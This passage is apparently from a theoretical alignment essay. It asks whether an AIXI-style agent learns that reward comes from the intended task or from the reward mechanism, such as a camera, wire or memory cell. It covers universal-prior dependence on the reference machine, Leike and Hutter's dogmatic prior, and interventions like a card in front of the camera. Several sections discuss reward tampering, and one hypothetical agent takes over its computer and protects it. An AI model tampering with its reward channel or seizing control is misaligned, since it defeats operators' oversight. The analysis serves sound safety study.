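A physical program can also make actions matter using far fewer bits. Christiano gives the deliberately silly example of a program that ignores the agent's actions unless they spell out one particular string of 19 binary digits, which earns a large reward. Specifying the string takes about 19 bits, and the check and the reward take some more code. The total is far less than 10,000 bits, so if Christiano is right about the length of the full input rule, such programs have much more weight than either of the physical hypotheses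 about reward. They belong to neither the task class nor the mechanism class.

The main reply to Christiano is that AIXI's programs read the actions from a tape, so only their own length counts against them. A commenter on *AIXI and Existential Despair* therefore calls the actions "basically 'free'". Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI with a variant they call *joint AIXI*, in which programs must generate the actions as well as the percepts. Up to a constant factor, joint AIXI gives a history the weight

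$$ \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=a_1e_1\dots a_te_t*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The reply to Christiano answers only part of the argument. The tape supplies the content of each action without lengthening the program, but a physical program still needs code that connects the tape to a wire or a motor. That code can be any computable rule, however odd. If two motor commands swap effects from step 1,000 onwards, the rule needs about ten extra bits for the number 1,000 and a few more for the swap. But the connecting code always adds some length, and a program that can ignore the tape without making mistakes doesn't need it.

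Whether a program can ignore the tape depends on the agent. Wyeth and Hutter point out that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypothesis class doesn't include the process that produces its actions. No program can simulate AIXI exactly, so one that ignores the tape will eventually get actions wrong, and it will need a correction each time a wrong action affects the percepts. At one bit per correction, a 10,000-bit input rule becomes the shorter option after 10,000 corrections. In an extreme case, the environment returns each action as the next percept, so a program that reads the tape can be tiny, while one that ignores it has to reconstruct every action the agent ever took. Christiano, however, was writing about a physical approximation to AIXI, which runs on an ordinary computer. A physical program can simulate that computer, so it may never need a correction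 even if it ignores the tape.

Joint AIXI changes the chess comparison too, because the game program would then have to produce the agent's own moves. Specifying one of 32 legal moves takes 5 bits, so the lead of 8,320 bits would be gone after 1,664 moves. A short description of how the agent plays would slow the loss, but a physical model that contained the agent's computer could predict the moves with no extra bits if the agent is computable. The task's lead in chess therefore depends partly on Hutter's decision not to make programs produce the actions. Nobody is proposing joint AIXI as a better design. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that Wyeth and Hutter introduced it to show how this approach fails for an agent that is part of its own environment.

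### The length of a human intention

Outside closed games, the task hypothesis also needs the world model, so the comparison depends on the length of each hypothesis's reward readout. Some tasks have short readouts. If an agent's job is to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees, describing the air temperature might take only a few bits more than describing the thermometer reading. An intention such as "do work that satisfies the operator" is harder to describe briefly.

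Even this may be short if the world model already represents what the operator wants in order to predict what she does, because the readout then only has to point to that representation. Armstrong and Mindermann dispute that wants can be inferred from behaviour. They consider an agent that learns a person's values by watching her, and assume it already knows her policy $\pi$, meaning what she would do in every situation. The agent then tries to split the policy into a *reward function* $R$, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. The pair fits if $p(R) = \pi$.

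Too many pairs of planner and reward function fit a person's behaviour, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and still produces that behaviour. For example, a woman may want to be healthy but eat chocolate when she is tired. Each of the following pairs predicts exactly what she does.

| Planner and reward function | What the pair attributes to her |
|---|---|
| $(p_\pi,\ 0)$ | She wants nothing, and just behaves as she does |
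| $(p_g,\ R_\pi)$ | At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does |
| $(-p_g,\ -R_\pi)$ | She hates whatever she does, and always picks the worst option |
| $(\dot p,\ \dot R)$ | She wants to be healthy, and gives in when she is tired |
| $(-\dot p,\ -\dot R)$ | She wants to be unhealthy, and chooses as if she wanted the opposite |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the top three pairs degenerate. $R_\pi$ gives 1 for the action her policy takes and 0 for any other, and the "greedy" planner $p_g$ picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The fourth pair is the reasonable one, and the last reverses both its planner and its reward function.

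Preferring simpler pairs doesn't rule out the degenerate ones. A few more lines of code can turn a program for any pair that fits into a program for a degenerate pair, by running the original to obtain $\pi$ and building the new pair from it. If these lines take at most $c$ bits, every degenerate pair is at most $c$ bits longer than the shortest pair that fits. Similarly, the reversed pair is within $c$ bits of the reasonable pair. Both results assume a programming language in which these basic operations are short. The paper acknowledges that in a contrived language the reasonable pair could be a single symbol and all the others enormously long.

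These results would matter little if the reasonable pair were itself the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't, though they call their arguments mostly qualitative. One is that human bias is intricate. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another is that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. The reasonable pair must settle all of these choices, and behaviour alone may not be enough to settle them. They also note that people have searched for thousands of years, without success, for a simple rule for inferring what people want from how they behave.

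This reasoning overlooks a possibility: the shortest program for the woman's behaviour may compute what she wants and pass it through her planner. A degenerate pair would then contain that whole program plus some extra lines. If the extra lines took 10 bits, the prior would favour the reasonable pair over that degenerate pair by 1,024 to 1. The proofs allow this, because they show only that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum. The evidence about bias doesn't rule it out either. It shows that the reasonable pair is long, but the shortest program for her behaviour must also be long, because it has to reproduce those biases.

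The argument may also prove too much, since the same reasoning would suggest that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and that division also has degenerate versions. One version has laws that do nothing and "initial conditions" that list every event. Another has empty initial conditions and a law that specifies which events follow. A program can build either version from the correct physics with a few extra lines.

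The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks, though. A physicist mainly needs predictions, and predicting events corresponds to knowing the woman's policy. The agent in the paper has this from the start and still doesn't know what she wants. The reasonable pair also carries information that the degenerate pairs lack, namely how far each of her actions falls short of what would be best for her. Call this $b$. For the degenerate pairs it is trivial, because they imply that she never goes wrong or that she goes wrong by the same amount at every step. For the reasonable pair it is a complicated function, and since the pair determines both $\pi$ and $b$,

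$$K(\dot p, \dot R) \ge K(\pi, b) - O(1) = K(\pi) + K(b \mid \pi^*) - O(1)$$

The reasonable pair can be among the shortest only if there is a short rule for deriving her mistakes from her behaviour. Nobody has found such a rule, which is some evidence that none exists. The evidence isn't strong, because nobody has found the shortest program for a person's behaviour either, and the rule might be obvious to someone who had found that program.

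The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. A planner that picks the best action and one that picks the worst differ by about one instruction, so neither is much shorter. In physics a double reversal is harmless because the predictions stay the same. But an agent meant to serve the woman takes $R$ out of the pair and maximises it, so if $R$ has the wrong sign, the agent will work to make her ill.

### What changes when the rewards arrive directly

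AIXI receives its rewards as numbers instead of inferring them from someone's behaviour, and it discards any program that predicts a wrong number. Suppose the operator gives 1 for good work and 0 for bad. A readout that always gives 0, like the reward function in $(p_\pi, 0)$, fails at the first 1. One that follows $R_\pi$ gives 1 whatever she does, so it fails at the first 0. One that reverses the sign of her satisfaction gets every reward wrong. An agent that receives rewards can therefore rule out the degenerate and reversed reward functions.

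The gap between predicting a person and describing what she wants does carry over. A world model can predict every word the operator types and every key she presses without containing anything a short readout could identify as her satisfaction. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right that wants require information beyond behaviour, the task readout must supply that information, which may take hundreds of bits. The key press needs no such addition because it is behaviour. A readout that outputs "the key she presses" is a mechanism hypothesis, and it is the nearest counterpart to $(p_g, R_\pi)$ because it treats what she does as what matters. Unlike $R_\pi$, it fits the record, since she presses 1 on some occasions and 0 on others.

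The intended task takes fewer bits to specify if the shortest program for her behaviour computes her satisfaction as a step towards computing the key press. Picking out one of a million intermediate values takes 20 bits, as many as the mechanism readout. Satisfaction could take fewer, because an efficient program gives short names to the quantities it uses most, and satisfaction would help to predict her tone and her next request as well as the key press. If it were one of the 32 most-used quantities, 5 bits would be enough to name it, and the task's explanation would be 15 bits shorter than one with a 20-bit mechanism readout. This advantage disappears if the memory cell is right next to the place where the program reads the observations, because the mechanism readout then needs only a few bits too.

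Direct rewards also leave some uncertainty about what the agent should maximise, because they might be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann compare an agent that doesn't know the right reward function to one whose reward channel may be corrupted in any way. They cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and co-authors that, in such a case, every policy has some possible reward function for which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss. But the theorem treats every reward function as possible without assigning them probabilities. AIXI does weight its hypotheses, so for AIXI the theorem shows that a bad outcome is possible, not that the prior favours it.

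The number of bits needed to describe a broad intention also depends on how the hypothesis refers to it. In Cohen's magic box example, the designers want a better world. Spelling out what makes a world better could take an enormous number of bits, but "the number on the box" takes very few, and a program that uses this description still counts as a task hypothesis because the box is never wrong. With a human operator, the equally short description is "what she reports". A program that uses it is a mechanism hypothesis, because her reports can be mistaken and the agent can influence them.

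## The view that the prior gives no verdict of its own

Every bit count so far has assumed a programming language. The task readout might take 200 bits and the mechanism readout 20 in one language, and the reverse in another. (The bit counts for hypotheses in this section are again illustrative.) Some people conclude that the universal prior favours neither hypothesis until someone chooses the reference machine. The standard defence of the prior is a theorem from the 1960s that limits how much this choice can matter.

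### The invariance theorem

Write $K_U(x)$ for the complexity of $x$ on machine $U$. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

The constant depends on the two machines but not on $x$. Since $U$ is universal, it can run an interpreter for $V$'s language. Putting that interpreter in front of any program for $V$ gives a program for $U$ with the same output. So $K_U(x)$ exceeds $K_V(x)$ by at most the length of the interpreter, and the same argument works in the other direction. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) takes $c$ to be the sum of the two interpreters' lengths, though the length of the longer one would be enough.

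The constant hardly matters for long objects. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, quote Kolmogorov's remark that complexities measured in reasonable languages should differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He therefore thought the complexity of *War and Peace* was well defined for practical purposes. A few hundred bits are a tiny fraction of a long novel's description.

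A comparison of two hypotheses depends on the difference between their complexities, which can be small even when both are long. Let $L_U = K_U(\text{task}) - K_U(\text{mechanism})$ be the mechanism's lead on machine $U$. A change of machine can lengthen one hypothesis by $c$ and shorten the other by $c$, so the theorem guarantees only that

$$|L_U - L_V| \le 2c$$

If $c$ is 500 bits, a 180-bit lead for the mechanism on one machine could become a 1,180-bit lead on another, or an 820-bit lead for the task. Even a constant of 91 bits would allow a reversal. Two particular machines may still favour the same hypothesis, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

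Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains the limits of the theorem by whether one chooses the machines or the sequence first. If one fixes two machines and then considers longer and longer sequences, the complexities per symbol converge. If one fixes the sequence and then chooses the machines, the difference between its complexities "can be literally anything". The task and mechanism hypotheses are likewise fixed and don't get longer as the agent gains experience, so the constant never becomes small relative to their length.

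### A language for each verdict

It is easy to build languages that rank the two hypotheses differently. In a base language, the world model and the observation readout might together take 10,300 bits, the task readout 200 and the mechanism readout 20. A second language adds one instruction for "the operator's goal". In this language, a program that begins with 0 runs the rest of its code and then applies the built-in 200-bit task readout. A program that begins with 1 runs the rest as an ordinary program in the base language, so the second language can do everything the base language can, with programs one bit longer. A third language instead has a built-in instruction for "this register", the one that stores the agent's reward.

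| Language | Task hypothesis (bits) | Mechanism hypothesis (bits) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base language | 10,500 | 10,320 | $2^{180}$ to 1 for the mechanism |
| With an instruction for the operator's goal | 10,301 | 10,321 | About a million to 1 for the task |
| With an instruction for the register | 10,501 | 10,301 | $2^{200}$ to 1 for the mechanism |

Real machine code does not resemble the third language. The mechanism hypothesis has to specify a register inside the modelled world, in a computer that the program simulates, and ordinary instruction sets have no name for that register. An x86 instruction can name a register in three bits, but only a register of the machine that runs the hypothesis.

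More extreme languages are possible. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller defines a universal computer on which the one-bit program "0" prints a given string of a million random bits. Every other program works as before once a 1 is added to the front. If the same construction gives the whole task hypothesis a one-bit program, the mechanism hypothesis still takes 10,321 bits, so the prior favours the task hypothesis by 10,320 bits.

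That lead far exceeds the 20-bit limit that a shared world model seemed to impose. The limit holds only up to a constant, and in this language the constant is over 10,000 bits. So Cohen's weaker assumption, that the agent won't find the task hypothesis far more plausible from the start, also depends on the machine.

One can also build a language that produces a tie. Bauwens and colleagues show how to construct a language in which a hundred chosen functions each add at most ten bits. If both readouts were among those functions and had codes of equal length, the two hypotheses would be about equally likely. Using this language would be as much a choice as using any of the others.

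### Why more data need not help

Defenders of the prior often reply that evidence eventually makes the choice of machine irrelevant. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) gives the usual reasoning, which is that the invariance theorem limits how far two priors can differ, so Bayesian updating overrides the difference after finitely many steps. For example, a 500-bit disadvantage disappears after 500 percepts if the disfavoured hypothesis gives each of them twice the probability that its rival does.

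This works only if the two hypotheses give the percepts different probabilities, and the task and mechanism hypotheses give them the same probabilities as long as nobody tampers with the device. Suppose one agent's language has the goal instruction and another's has the register instruction. After a million rounds without tampering, the first agent's odds are still a million to 1 for the task, and the second's are still $2^{200}$ to 1 for the mechanism. The agents may have predicted every reward equally well, but they still disagree as much as they did at the start about what would happen if someone overwrote the register.

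The reply is weaker still for agents that someone could build. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) accepts that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate, but points out that their computable approximations are not guaranteed to. So a defender who appeals to approximations because nobody can compute the prior can't also appeal to convergence to answer the objection that the prior depends on the machine.

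### Bad universal priors

For an agent that chooses actions, the choice of machine can do more damage than it does for a predictor. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem. Their main tool is a lemma about mixing. Take a universal mixture $\xi$, the weighted blend of all AIXI's candidate worlds, and any environment $\rho$ from the same class. For rational $q > 0$ and $q' \ge 0$ with $q + q' \le 1$,

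$$\xi' = q\,\xi + q'\rho$$

is also a universal mixture. Every hypothesis keeps some weight, and $\rho$ gets extra. Someone who picks the prior can therefore give a favourite hypothesis any share of the total short of all of it.

One of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the *indifference prior*, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. Suppose the only actions are 0 and 1. The machine treats the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask, flips the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1, and runs the rest of the program on the altered actions. Since all masks are equally likely, the modelled world receives a random string of actions whatever the agent does. Every policy then has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and a longer lifetime would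 require a different machine.

Their *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy. Let $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ be the future reward that mixture $\xi$ expects from policy $\pi$ after history $h$, discounted over time and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem is as follows. Let $\pi$ be any computable policy, $\xi$ any universal mixture and $\varepsilon$ any number greater than 0. Then there is a universal mixture $\xi'$ such that, for every history $h$ that is consistent with $\pi$ and satisfies

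$$V^\pi_\xi(h) > \varepsilon,$$

the action $\pi(h)$ is the only optimal action under $\xi'$. An AIXI with prior $\xi'$ therefore does what $\pi$ prescribes for as long as $\xi$ expects $\pi$ to earn more than $\varepsilon$.

The proof uses an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation it gives reward 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". The new prior is

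$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$$

As long as the agent follows $\pi$, both parts predict the same percepts, so their shares stay at $\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$ for $\nu$ and $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$ for $\xi$. Both also agree on the value of continuing with $\pi$, which is more than $\varepsilon$ by assumption. If the agent deviates, it gets nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so deviating is worth at most

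$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 < \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI assigns 99 per cent probability to the punishing environment. It would have to deviate to find out that the punishment isn't real, and it expects at most 0.0099 from deviating.

If the expected value of $\pi$ under $\xi$ falls to $\varepsilon$ or below, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent follows $\pi$, because the agent has little to lose by deviating. But an agent can do badly even while that value stays above $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter consider a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and a policy that gets only every third bit right. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on this policy, although tossing a coin would do better. This does not work on an agent that cares only about its next reward, because such an agent ignores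 the threat of later punishment.

These results undermine two senses in which Hutter had shown AIXI to be optimal. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a second policy seems to do better than the first, some environment reproduces the history up to a point where their actions differ, then rewards the first policy forever and never rewards the second.

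AIXI also gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments using the universal prior, but only if the measure and the agent use the same universal Turing machine. If the machines differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and for some choice of machine a policy of doing nothing scores almost the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it actually takes.

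### Dogmas about the reward channel

Leike and Hutter don't discuss where rewards come from, so applying their theorem to the task and the mechanism is an inference. Suppose one computable policy does the operator's work and never touches the memory cell, while another does the work for 1,000 steps and then carries out a specific plan to take over the computer and protect it. If each policy's expected reward under $\xi$ stays above $\varepsilon$ throughout, then AIXI keeps doing the work under one universal prior and carries out the takeover under another. Both agents follow Hutter's formula exactly and differ only in their prior.

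Neither agent needs a particular belief about what its reward depends on. The working agent leaves the memory cell alone because it expects zero reward forever if it departs from its routine in any way, even to make a harmless improvement to its work.

The mixing lemma can also be used to set AIXI's initial beliefs about reward. Under the prior $\xi' = 0.01\,\xi + 0.99\,\rho$, AIXI starts out at least 99 per cent confident that reward depends on the task if $\rho$ is a task hypothesis, or that it depends on the mechanism if $\rho$ is a mechanism hypothesis. Some universal priors therefore favour the intended task and others favour the mechanism, though the remaining one per cent could still affect the agent's decisions.

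This shows only that such priors exist. Someone who picked a reference machine without thinking about reward channels would be unlikely to pick one whose prior assigns high probability to punishment for every departure from a particular policy. Languages like the one with an instruction for the operator's goal are harder to dismiss, because they differ from an ordinary language by a single convenient feature.

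### Whether shorter means likelier

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, denies that the formalism supports the claim that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. One might appeal to that claim to object that these priors are perverse because they ignore simplicity. The argument he examines is that Solomonoff's predictors favour sequences with short descriptions and converge to the truth in essentially every case, so a preference for simplicity seems to lead to the truth.

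Sterkenburg's reply relies on a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter. A hypothesis is *effective* if an algorithm can approximate its probabilities from below. The theorem shows that two methods yield exactly the same class of predictors: choosing a universal machine and weighting its programs by length, and choosing any effective set of positive weights over all the effective hypotheses. The second method doesn't use program length. The proof of convergence doesn't need it either, because the total expected error has a finite bound whenever the true process has some prior weight, however that weight was chosen. The predictors succeed because the true process is among their hypotheses, so a prior that favoured complicated hypotheses would also succeed if it gave every effective hypothesis some weight. Sterkenburg says the argument therefore shows only that predictors that assume an effective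 process are reliable if the process is effective.

His critique doesn't change what a given AIXI would do, because AIXI acts on its weights whether or not anyone can justify them. But it limits what we can conclude from a bit count. If the mechanism hypothesis is 180 bits shorter in some language, that alone isn't evidence that reward comes from the mechanism, and it doesn't give a designer a reason to prefer that language to one that ranks the hypotheses the other way.

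Solomonoff came to accept this subjectivity. Sterkenburg quotes him as saying that for a long time he considered dependence on the choice of machine "a serious flaw" and looked for an objective machine. In his later writings he treated the choice as a way to give the predictor prior information.

### The search for a natural machine

The best defence of the bit counts is that nobody would use a rigged language, and that natural ones have short interpreters for one another. The strength of this defence depends on how short those interpreters are. As Bauwens and colleagues recount, Leonid Levin pointed out in 1977 that complexity often appears in an exponent, as it does in the Solomonoff prior, so the constant added by switching languages would have to be only tens of bits to be acceptable in practice. He thought one version of his own construction might achieve this, but it seems nobody has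 used it since.

Their own rough estimate is much higher, with constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits, because interpreters for languages such as Pascal once fitted into several kilobytes. The table shows how each figure would affect two of the leads, the mechanism's 180 bits and the task's 8,320 bits in chess.

| Constant between natural languages | Largest change in a lead | Is the 180-bit lead safe? | Is the 8,320-bit lead safe? |
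|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bits (in line with Levin's hope) | 100 bits | Yes | Yes |
| 300 bits (in line with Kolmogorov's remark) | 600 bits | No | Yes |
| 10,000 bits (low end of the estimate from interpreters) | 20,000 bits | No | No |

A lead of 15 or 20 bits isn't safe in any row. Very compact languages do exist. John Tromp designed one, based on combinatory logic, whose universal program takes only 425 bits. For this language he proved that

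$$K(x, y) \le K(x) + K(y \mid x^*) + 1876$$

This is one half of the chain rule that splits a hypothesis into its world model and readouts, with the unknown constant replaced by a number. The true error may be much smaller than 1,876 bits, and much of it should cancel when two hypotheses have the same structure, but the proven bound is about ten times the 180-bit lead.

The defence also needs a definition of "natural". Müller made the main attempt, starting from the idea that unnatural computers are hard to emulate. The computer with a one-bit program for a million random bits needs only one extra bit to emulate an ordinary computer, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to emulate it. Müller therefore imagined a random walk in which each computer, fed random bits, turns into one of the computers it can emulate. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, the computers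 it visited most often would count as natural.

A random walk among computers that emulate one another does not settle into stable frequencies. Müller constructs an endless chain of computers, each of which emulates the next with a probability that approaches 1, so the walk can move along the chain forever and never return. Some restricted sets of computers do have stable frequencies, but relabelling all the outputs turns any such set into another that works equally well. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face this ambiguity. Here, a relabelling could swap the task hypothesis with the mechanism hypothesis and leave everything else unchanged, so whichever hypothesis had been ahead would trail by the same margin.

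Leike and Hutter consider a simpler test, which accepts a machine only if it and some reference machine have short interpreters for each other. They concede that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. The test is also too lenient for this purpose, because a limit of a few hundred bits would admit the language with the goal instruction, which reverses the verdict. The base language needs little more than 200 bits to imitate that language, and one bit is enough in the other direction.

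Recent work hasn't removed the choice of reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* fixes one. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies a prior over universal machines, so that predictions average over all of them. But Young proves that this yields the same class of priors as choosing a single machine. Someone still has to decide how much weight each machine gets, and those weights can favour either hypothesis.

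*Realism about the external world* (2026) accepts that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine. For a theory built on priors of this kind, it counts only the predictions that hold for every choice. By that standard, the prior makes no prediction about whether AIXI will favour the task or the mechanism. Even in chess, the task's enormous lead over the physical account does not hold for every choice, since some universal machine has a one-bit program for the physical account.

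A less strict approach would be to learn the language from data. Bauwens and colleagues suggest, not altogether seriously, that a large language model's probabilities might stand in for the universal prior, though people would have to agree on the model and its training data. A model trained on human writing might well have short codes for what people want, and so favour the task, but that preference would come from the training data. Sterkenburg remarks in his 2026 chapter that arguments for a particular machine "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases".

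## What evidence could separate the two hypotheses

The choice of language can give either hypothesis a lead, but the lead is finite, and enough evidence can overturn it. Written in bits, the odds form of Bayes' rule becomes a sum of prior and evidence:

$$\log_2 \frac{w(\text{task} \mid h)}{w(\text{mech} \mid h)} \approx K(\text{mech}) - K(\text{task}) + \sum_{t} \log_2 \frac{\text{task}(e_t)}{\text{mech}(e_t)}$$

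Here $\text{task}(e_t)$ is the probability that the task hypothesis gave to the percept at step $t$, given the history and the agent's latest action, and $\text{mech}(e_t)$ is the same for the mechanism hypothesis. A lead of 180 bits takes 180 bits of evidence to remove, whichever language produced it. (The lengths of hypotheses in this section are illustrative, but the costs of recording errors are calculated.)

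A single wrong prediction rules out a hypothesis that makes definite predictions. *AIXIjs* (2017) therefore describes Bayesian updating as a generalisation of Karl Popper's conjecture and refutation. When a hypothesis allows for chance, an unlikely percept lowers the agent's belief in it without ruling it out, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes.

### Why accurate predictions are not enough

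If the true environment $\mu$ is deterministic, Rathmanner and Hutter measure the universal prior's error at each step as the probability that the agent gave to percepts that didn't occur. These errors add up to at most $K(\mu) \ln 2$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\mu$. If that program took 10,320 bits, the total error could not exceed about 7,150 however long the agent ran, and the average error over a million steps would be at most about 0.7 per cent. If the environment involves chance, a similar bound applies to the expected squares of the errors.

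The bound was made for predicting a sequence, and an agent's actions affect what comes next. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explains why it still applies. Once the agent's policy $\pi$ is fixed, the policy and the environment together produce a single stream of actions and percepts, and predicting that stream is ordinary sequence prediction. The agent also learns how much reward its policy will bring:

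$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h) \to 0$$

with probability 1 as the history $h$ gets longer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves this for every policy and every environment in the agent's class. It proves the same for an agent that uses only the single best model, the one with the smallest total of program length and bits needed to correct its predictions.

The same $\pi$ appears on both sides of the formula, so the theorem shows only that the agent learns the value of what it does. *Exploration Potential* (2016) stresses that the agent's model of the world need not converge to the truth. An agent that never touches the camera or the memory cell can predict every reward perfectly for a million steps and still be wrong about what tampering would do.

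Even an agent that does tamper can be badly wrong the first time, because the bound limits the total error but not when it occurs. An agent might predict a million rewards almost perfectly and reach odds of a million to 1 in favour of the task. If it then covers the box with a card, it expects the reward to follow the box and gives the reward that actually arrives a probability of about one in a million. This mistake adds slightly less than 1 to a total error that can reach 7,150.

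Underestimates of untried plans tend to last longer than overestimates. An agent that overestimates a plan is likely to carry it out and discover its mistake, but an agent that underestimates a plan may never try it, and then, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* observes, it doesn't learn that the plan was better. A wrong belief in the task hypothesis leads to underestimates. If that hypothesis is wrong, a card with a high number on it would raise the reward, at least until someone removed it, but an agent that believes the hypothesis expects no gain from the card and may never try it. The punishing environment in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior keeps its weight for a similar reason, since the agent never takes the action that would expose it.

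### Errors that happen by accident

The world may supply a test that the agent didn't plan. Imagine that in 1,000 rounds the operator hits the wrong key five times, so that five rewards don't match her satisfaction. A deterministic task hypothesis fails at the first of them. A longer program survives, one that computes her satisfaction and then reverses the reward in five listed rounds. It takes about 10 bits to name one round out of 1,000, so five rounds take about 50 bits. The order of the list doesn't matter, which saves about 7:

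$$\log_2 \binom{1000}{5} = \log_2 (8.25 \times 10^{12}) \approx 43 \text{ bits}$$

The program must also encode the number of rounds on the list. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (Boullé, Clérot and Hue, 2016) analyses this kind of code, which uses $\log_2 1001$, or about 10 bits, to encode the number of exceptions. This brings the total to 53 bits.

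Treating the errors as random noise takes about as many bits. A program might specify an error rate of one reward in 200 without specifying which rewards are wrong. It then gives each error a probability of 1/200 and each correct reward a probability of 199/200, and loses 45 bits of likelihood over the thousand rounds. Stating the error rate takes a few more bits, about 5 in the most refined code that Boullé and colleagues consider, for a total of 51. At this rate, each error lowers the task hypothesis's likelihood by roughly 9 bits, including the small loss from the correct rewards around it.

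The hypothesis "reward is the key she pressed" needs the same 43 bits if the reward is the only trace that a slip leaves. The key and the reward agree in all 1,000 rounds, but the agent doesn't see the key, so a program that models her fingers must still specify the five rounds in which they slipped. The odds therefore don't change.

The mechanism hypothesis gains only if something else reveals when the errors occur. A typed apology does, since any program that predicts the apology must already contain the slip. Glare can too. In Cohen's magic box example, sunlight on the display might make the character-recognition program read a 3 as an 8. The agent sees the glare in the camera image, so a hypothesis that models the character-recognition program predicts the wrong reward without having to list the error. The task hypothesis has to list each misreading, so it would lose a 15-bit lead after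 two of them. A 180-bit lead would last for about 20 misreadings, or roughly 4,000 rounds at the same error rate.

| What happens in five of 1,000 rounds | Added cost for the task hypothesis | Added cost for the mechanism hypothesis | Gain for the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips that show only in the reward | 43 bits | 43 bits | None |
| Misreadings that the image predicts | 43 bits | 0 bits | 43 bits |

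This loss is limited, however, because the task hypothesis can replace the list with a rule, such as "a 3 counts as an 8 when there is glare". If the rule takes 40 bits, it is shorter than the list from the fifth misreading onwards, and later misreadings add nothing to the loss. Rathmanner and Hutter describe the epicycles of Greek astronomy as repairs of this sort, which made the theory fit the observed planets again but also made it more complex.

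Adding one rule for glare and another for slips repairs the task hypothesis, so that it predicts the same rewards as the mechanism hypothesis in every kind of accident so far. More accidents of those kinds can't refute it, and only the length of its rules counts against it. But it still predicts that a card in front of the camera would not change the reward.

Accidents can also refute some versions of the mechanism hypothesis. If the operator presses 0 by mistake and corrects it to 1 before the value reaches the agent, then "reward is the first key she presses" is wrong for that round, while "reward is her satisfaction" and "reward is the value in the memory cell" are both right. No error earlier in the chain can refute the memory-cell version, because the memory cell is the last link and the agent's reward is whatever it delivers.

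### A card in front of the camera

A deliberate test can separate the hypotheses without waiting for a suitable accident. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen gives the example of putting a sheet of paper between the magic box and the camera. Say the box shows 0.31 and the paper shows 0.90. Under the task hypothesis, the reward should be 0.31, because the paper doesn't change how good the world is. Under the hypothesis that reward is the number the camera records, it should be 0.90, which is what the agent receives.

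This observation refutes a deterministic task hypothesis, while one that allows for misreadings only loses weight. If it gives a misreading a probability of one in a thousand and treats the 100 wrong two-digit values as equally likely, then 0.90 had a probability of one in 100,000. The card therefore reduces its weight by about 17 bits. Two cards with different numbers are enough to remove a 20-bit lead, and eleven are enough to remove a 180-bit lead. Unlike an accident, the card lets the agent choose both the moment and the number, so the mechanism hypothesis predicts the exact reward in advance.

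The agent needs to know what the box shows while the card is covering it. Without a second view, it might suppose that the number on the box rose to 0.90 when the card covered it, perhaps because the card improved the world. It can check by removing the card or by trying one that shows 0.05. A program in which the world gets better and worse to match each card needs extra code to produce that match.

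Cohen's card can show whether reward comes from the box or from something later in the chain, but not whether that later source is the camera, the wire or the memory cell. Testing each of those requires its own intervention further along the chain.

| Intervention | Reward if it follows the box | If it follows the camera | If it follows the wire | If it follows the memory cell | Reward received |
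|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Card showing 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Signal for 0.90 put on the wire | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 written to the memory cell | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

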